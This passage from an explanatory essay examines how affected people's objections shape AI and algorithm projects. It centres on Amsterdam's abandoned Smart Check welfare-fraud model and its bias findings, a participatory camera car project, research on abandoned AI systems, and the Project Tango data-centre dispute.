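A trial can settle factual disputes, such as how often the software makes mistakes. Bondi and colleagues recommend introducing systems gradually, as Germany did with test routes for self-driving cars. Developers there gain more freedom only after meeting set criteria. But a small trial may miss rare harms. If 300 checks produce no serious error, the true rate could still be about 1 in 100. A trial also exposes real people to the system, so the agency needs the participants' consent if its rule gives them a veto.

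Trials also have a habit of continuing, and a "pilot" in more than 100 councils is already close to a rollout. The agency can reduce this risk by making the end of the trial automatic:

> The trial will run in two offices for volunteers only and end on 31 March. We will keep paying everyone during checks. An independent reviewer will examine every claim the software flags. We will use the software after that date only if the reviewer finds that it makes fewer mistakes than our caseworkers and most applicants in a wider secret ballot vote to keep it.

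This wording makes the agency justify the software, which stops unless the evidence and the applicants both support it. An applicant who doubts the error rate might accept those terms, but one who thinks the state should never profile people in need would not, because her objection doesn't depend on the trial's results.

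## What happened when affected people said no

Amsterdam developed software much like the benefits agency's and named it Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch). A council representing welfare recipients asked the city to stop. The city continued for another 20 months and then dropped the project. The dispute is among the best documented of its kind because the city gave journalists its code and helped them test it.

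### What Smart Check was for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to investigate the application. Investigators can ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes turn up at her home, and her payments may arrive late while they work. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the city's own figures, cited in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which is based on joint reporting by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*.

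The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first decision. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people while catching more of the applications with serious errors. They projected that it would save €2.4 million a year and that up to 125 residents would avoid debt collection.

They also knew how badly such software could go wrong. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and falsely accused nearly 35,000 parents. It resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam's team therefore chose a type of model that makes it fairly easy to see which facts about an applicant raised her score. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The final version used 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file, and left out nationality, gender and age.

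Officials defined fairness as wrongly flagging people from different groups at similar rates. For example, if the software wrongly flagged 10% of Dutch applicants, it should wrongly flag about 10% of other applicants too. Software that wrongly flagged half of every group would meet this definition, because it measures how evenly the burden falls but not whether the burden is acceptable.

### The Participation Council's objection

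The Participation Council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and people from interest groups, and advised the city on work and income. The Smart Check team gave the council a detailed presentation in late 2021, and two more meetings followed. Anke van der Vliet, a council member who had campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, told the journalists that "everyone was against it". In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

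According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, members objected because they thought it discriminatory to treat year of birth as a risk factor for fraud. They also considered it disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregular applications, and worried that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

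In its letter, the council supported the second objection by citing a fraud rate of only about 3% of applications. Among 1,600 applications, that would be 48. If a check wrongly flagged just 5% of the other 1,552, it would flag 78 honest people, more than the number of fraudsters. The argument is a little weaker than these numbers suggest, because the city was also searching for serious errors, so more than 48 applications may have deserved a check. The argument also applies to checks by caseworkers, although the council had criticised those too.

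The city acted mainly on the first objection. The team used fewer variables and removed those that could introduce bias, including age. It also took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had each approved the project, and the city decided to continue.

The team treated a request to stop as a list of corrections. A redesign could resolve the complaint about age, but only partly resolve the one about personal data, since any version of Smart Check had to process some. Resolving the complaint about democratic control required giving someone outside the team a real choice. Yet Amsterdam's elected city council heard about the pilot only in March 2023, a year after the letter and in the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the council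 was "being informed" instead of voting.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have approved Smart Check, because its members had "too much emotion" about the benefits system. He was probably right that no version would have satisfied the council, since changing the variables didn't address its main objections. But its members also gave reasons that didn't depend on their feelings about the benefits system, and one of their fears turned out to be justified.

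### Two accounts of the pilot

When the team tested its first model in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

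A model trained on past investigations can learn the investigators' prejudices and wrongly flag people from an ethnic group about which they made more mistakes. The team tried to correct for this by giving less weight to past cases in which applicants with non-Western nationalities had made significant errors, and more weight to similar cases involving Western nationalities. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

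Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that a model could pass this test and still be unfair to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. Correcting that unfairness might still leave a bias against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, which would be even harder to detect.

In the pilot, which ran from April to August 2023 by the city's account, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and a person reviewed each one as well. The journalists and the city describe the results differently:

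| | Pulitzer Center | openresearch.amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Finding applications that needed a check | No better than caseworkers | Appeared better than the old method |
| Effect on applicants | Flagged more people, although the aim was to flag fewer | Fewer false positives (people wrongly flagged) |
| Bias | More likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals | Inconclusive |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. If the software flagged more people but wrongly flagged fewer, it must have found more applications with real problems, which would make it better than the caseworkers. The two accounts may be using different comparisons, since "the old method" may not mean the caseworkers who reviewed the same applications during the pilot. The city's wording is cautious, and neither account includes the counts needed to resolve the conflict, so Smart Check's accuracy remains in doubt.

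The journalists have the stronger evidence on bias. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' data, so reporters sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. These tests also showed that Smart Check was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, which the city said it had not examined. The "inconclusive" result was still serious for the city. De Koning said the team could not "definitely" say the software did not discriminate.

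*Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, describes the system more favorably than either account. It claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judges applications better than staff do. The city wrote this before it had the pilot's results. The entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use but still includes both claims.

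### What ended the project

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. The council agreed in April 2024. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot was finally shelved in autumn 2024, which doesn't fit the other accounts.

The Participation Council's objection did not end the project by itself, since the city spent 20 months developing and testing Smart Check after receiving it. If the pilot had found no bias, the city would very probably have continued, even though the objections about personal data and democratic control would have been just as strong, because it would have had a working model and the prospect of saving €2.4 million a year.

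Bias was a more direct cause. The team knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the model's bias, which was close to a stop condition. But the first model had also been seriously biased, and the team had simply tried to fix it. In 2023, De Koning and others wanted to try again and thought they needed perhaps another 12 months.

By then, elected politicians knew about the project, and the software had scored real applicants. De Zwart formally advised the city in early November to stop using it. Groot Wassink later said that a pilot showing enormous bias would have been "very difficult to justify" and that other parties would have "rightly criticized" him. Lighthouse Reports also describes growing political pressure before officials ended the project. The most likely explanation is that the bias results made Smart Check hard to defend and that, because of political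 pressure, the team did not get another year to improve them.

The objection may have had some indirect influence. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city council's concerns reflected those of the Participation Council. But politicians who remembered the childcare benefits scandal could easily have had the same concerns without reading the letter. The consultation most clearly affected the list of variables. If the Participation Council had held a veto, the project would have ended in March 2022, before the city tested the software on anyone's application.

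### What the city went back to

The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The figure is rough, because existing staff did much of the work. IJmker recalled discussing with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents personally.

Stopping Smart Check also sent every application back to the caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the software, found this difficult to accept. The city had measured bias in both processes but cancelled only the software. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

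Van der Vliet replied that the council had always called the existing process discriminatory, so its members had not chosen the caseworkers over the software. She and other advocates wanted the city to work instead on benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, constant paperwork, and officials' distrust of recipients. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. The consultation was about Smart Check, so none of these proposals was under consideration.

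### A camera car that went ahead

In 2023 Amsterdam also began developing a vehicle that scans the streets with cameras and AI to help with urban planning and maintenance. This time the city set aside €30,000 for participation and required bidders for the AI contract to help with it. *Amsterdam's journey in participatory AI development* (2025), a case study by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, describes how the city involved residents in stages. An online survey of 862 people identified common concerns, and about 40 of them discussed the trade-offs in a focus group. A panel of 15, chosen to include both supporters and critics of AI, then worked on the design.

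Members of the focus group asked whether the vehicle should exist at all and looked for less intrusive alternatives. The team gave them time to discuss this, unlike the organisers of the Brussels jury on electricity, who had told facilitators to discourage the same question.

The residents' comments changed how long the city keeps the data, what the vehicle looks like, and when, where and how often it scans. The team recorded people's concerns in their own words, linked them to design decisions, and explained when it could not do what they wanted. Residents and city staff both considered the resulting system more legitimate because of their input. Participants also said they trusted the city more to use feedback.

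ECNL helped write the engagement framework that the pilot tested, so it was partly evaluating its own work. Its case study doesn't report how many people wanted no vehicle, or whether they were among those who found the result legitimate. Nor does it mention any finding that would have stopped the project. The team continued technical development during the consultation to save time, so the longer the consultation ran, the more work the team would have had to discard if it accepted a refusal.

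The two Amsterdam projects were more alike than their reputations suggest. In both, participants questioned the whole idea, and the city changed the design and continued. However, the Participation Council spoke for people whom Smart Check would investigate, and it gave one clear answer. The camera car's panel included both supporters and critics, and its task was to improve the design. The car also affects most residents in roughly the same way. These differences are a reason not to conclude that better facilitation could have made Smart Check acceptable to the people it screened.

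### How often refusals end AI projects

In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied why organisations abandon AI systems. They searched AIAAIC, a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms. Of its 2,109 entries, 143 mentioned a response such as "suspension" or "withdrawal". After they removed cases in which the system had survived or was not AI, 91 remained, about 4% of the database.

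Organisations abandoned 85% of these 91 systems after deployment. They stopped 5% during a pilot and another 5% at the proposal stage, or about five systems at each stage.

The researchers also surveyed 28 people who work on AI systems. These practitioners described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned and 5 that had continued although the practitioner thought they should have stopped. The reasons differ sharply between the two sources:

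| Reason that contributed | Database (91 systems) | Survey (12 abandoned projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | 48 | 6 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 38 | 1 |
| Problems during development, such as poor data or performance | 26 | 11 |
| Lack of money, time, computing power or expertise | 4 | 6 |
| Dynamics within the organisation | 3 | 8 |

A system can be listed under several reasons. The database figures come from the paper's text, which doesn't quite match its summary table. For example, the table gives 45 systems for stakeholder feedback instead of 48, and 10 for organisational dynamics instead of 3. By either count, stakeholder feedback contributed to about half of the cases.

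That half is poor evidence that consultation stops projects. In the database, "stakeholder feedback" often meant a backlash on social media, criticism from advocacy groups or an investigation by journalists. These critics were mostly objecting to systems already in use, and often had not been consulted. They could also embarrass the organisation in public, which Amsterdam's Participation Council could not do.

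The stated reason for a decision may be incomplete. An organisation may find it easier to cite its budget than to admit that its critics were right, so stakeholders may have more influence than these counts show. They may also have less, if an organisation credits the public for ending a project that was already failing.

### Why early stops are hard to find

Incident databases depend on public reports, and journalists seldom report on software that was never built. A team that drops an idea after a difficult meeting has harmed no one and has little reason to issue a statement, and it may not keep minutes. Chappidi and Singh add that abandoned projects receive fewer resources and less formal documentation, and that practitioners were more inclined to tell them about projects that had continued.

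This can distort the figures badly. Suppose organisations abandon 100 systems at the proposal stage and another 100 after deployment. If the public hears about 2 of the first group and 40 of the second, a database of the known cases will show that 95% of abandoned systems had reached deployment, although the true share is half. We therefore can't use the 85% in the real database to estimate how often organisations stop early.

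The survey found more early stops. Six of its 12 abandoned projects ended while the team was still defining the problem or collecting data, and stakeholder feedback contributed to four of those six. One team wanted to identify high-risk labour operations but also struggled to find reliable data on which operations were abusive. Two others were building tools for software engineers.

The fourth was a tool for finding business contacts in sustainability. Its team stopped while collecting data, and the practitioner cited only stakeholder feedback and dynamics within the organisation. The case documents feedback helping to end an AI project before anyone had built the system, but it is anonymous and has few details. Chappidi and Singh's category includes employees and users as well as the people a system affects, so the feedback may have come from the organisation's own staff. That would be a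 different situation from welfare recipients objecting to a city's system.

The survey includes only 12 abandoned projects, all from volunteers whom the researchers reached through professional networks, so it can't show how common any of this is. It does make it likely that organisations stop many projects without the public knowing. A named case in which consulting affected people ended an AI project at the outset would be stronger evidence, and such a case could easily exist without appearing in any database.

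Most of the practitioners also said their organisations had no specific process for deciding whether to abandon a project. In two of the five projects that continued against the practitioner's judgement, stakeholder feedback was one reason the practitioner thought the project should have stopped. One of those practitioners had warned that a system for extracting details from leases could invent information, but the client wanted an AI solution.

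### Stopped systems can return

Johnson and colleagues (2024) studied 40 public cases in which organisations abandoned an algorithm. According to Chappidi and Singh, the study describes a common six-stage process of "campaigns to abandon an algorithm", mostly against systems already in use. Johnson and colleagues also use the term "reincarnated" for algorithms that come back after an organisation has supposedly dropped them.

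Chappidi and Singh had to exclude many cases from their count because the system was not fully abandoned. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, then resumed operations in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme called Safe City, then appointed a new board to oversee it years later. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed facial analysis from its product and kept selling the rest. That change might satisfy someone who objected to facial analysis, but not someone who objected to software judging applicants at all.

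Many of the surveyed practitioners also expected their organisations to try again. They mentioned conditions such as more time, more staff and a close partnership with front-line organisations. Three said their organisations had found it cheaper or easier to have the work done externally. After people persuade an agency not to build a system, it may therefore buy a similar one.

Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations write down the conditions for reopening an abandoned project. In the elephant district, the team could promise to hold a new ballot of hunters before reviving the cameras or buying them from another supplier. Otherwise a future manager could treat the refusal as applying only to the old design.

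Amsterdam has no publicly known safeguard of this kind. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, told the journalists that it would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again: "Niente, zero, nada." But he also suggested that it was perhaps just too early to use AI for this purpose. The Participation Council ceased to exist in 2024, so the city will have to consult someone else if it reconsiders.

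Even a binding refusal may stop less than it appears to. In July 2026, after more than 12 hours of debate, the elected commissioners of Palm Beach County, Florida, rejected the expansion of Project Tango, a planned AI data centre (Hoffman, 2026, *Palm Beach County commissioners reject Project Tango AI data center*). Their vote was binding but covered only the expansion, and the developers already had the right to build a smaller centre (WLRN, 2026). On 28 September the landowner's lawyer threatened to sue the county and warned that its zoning director could be personally liable (Engelhardt, 2026, *Project Tango lawyer threatened county*). On 7 October the zoning director approved a larger centre than the existing permit allowed, with conditions, through an administrative review. Palm Beach County's *Project Tango* lists a further pending application that would bring the site's data centre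 space to about 1.9 million square feet. The plan that the commissioners rejected had about 1 million square feet of data centre space, with most of the remaining space for warehouses.
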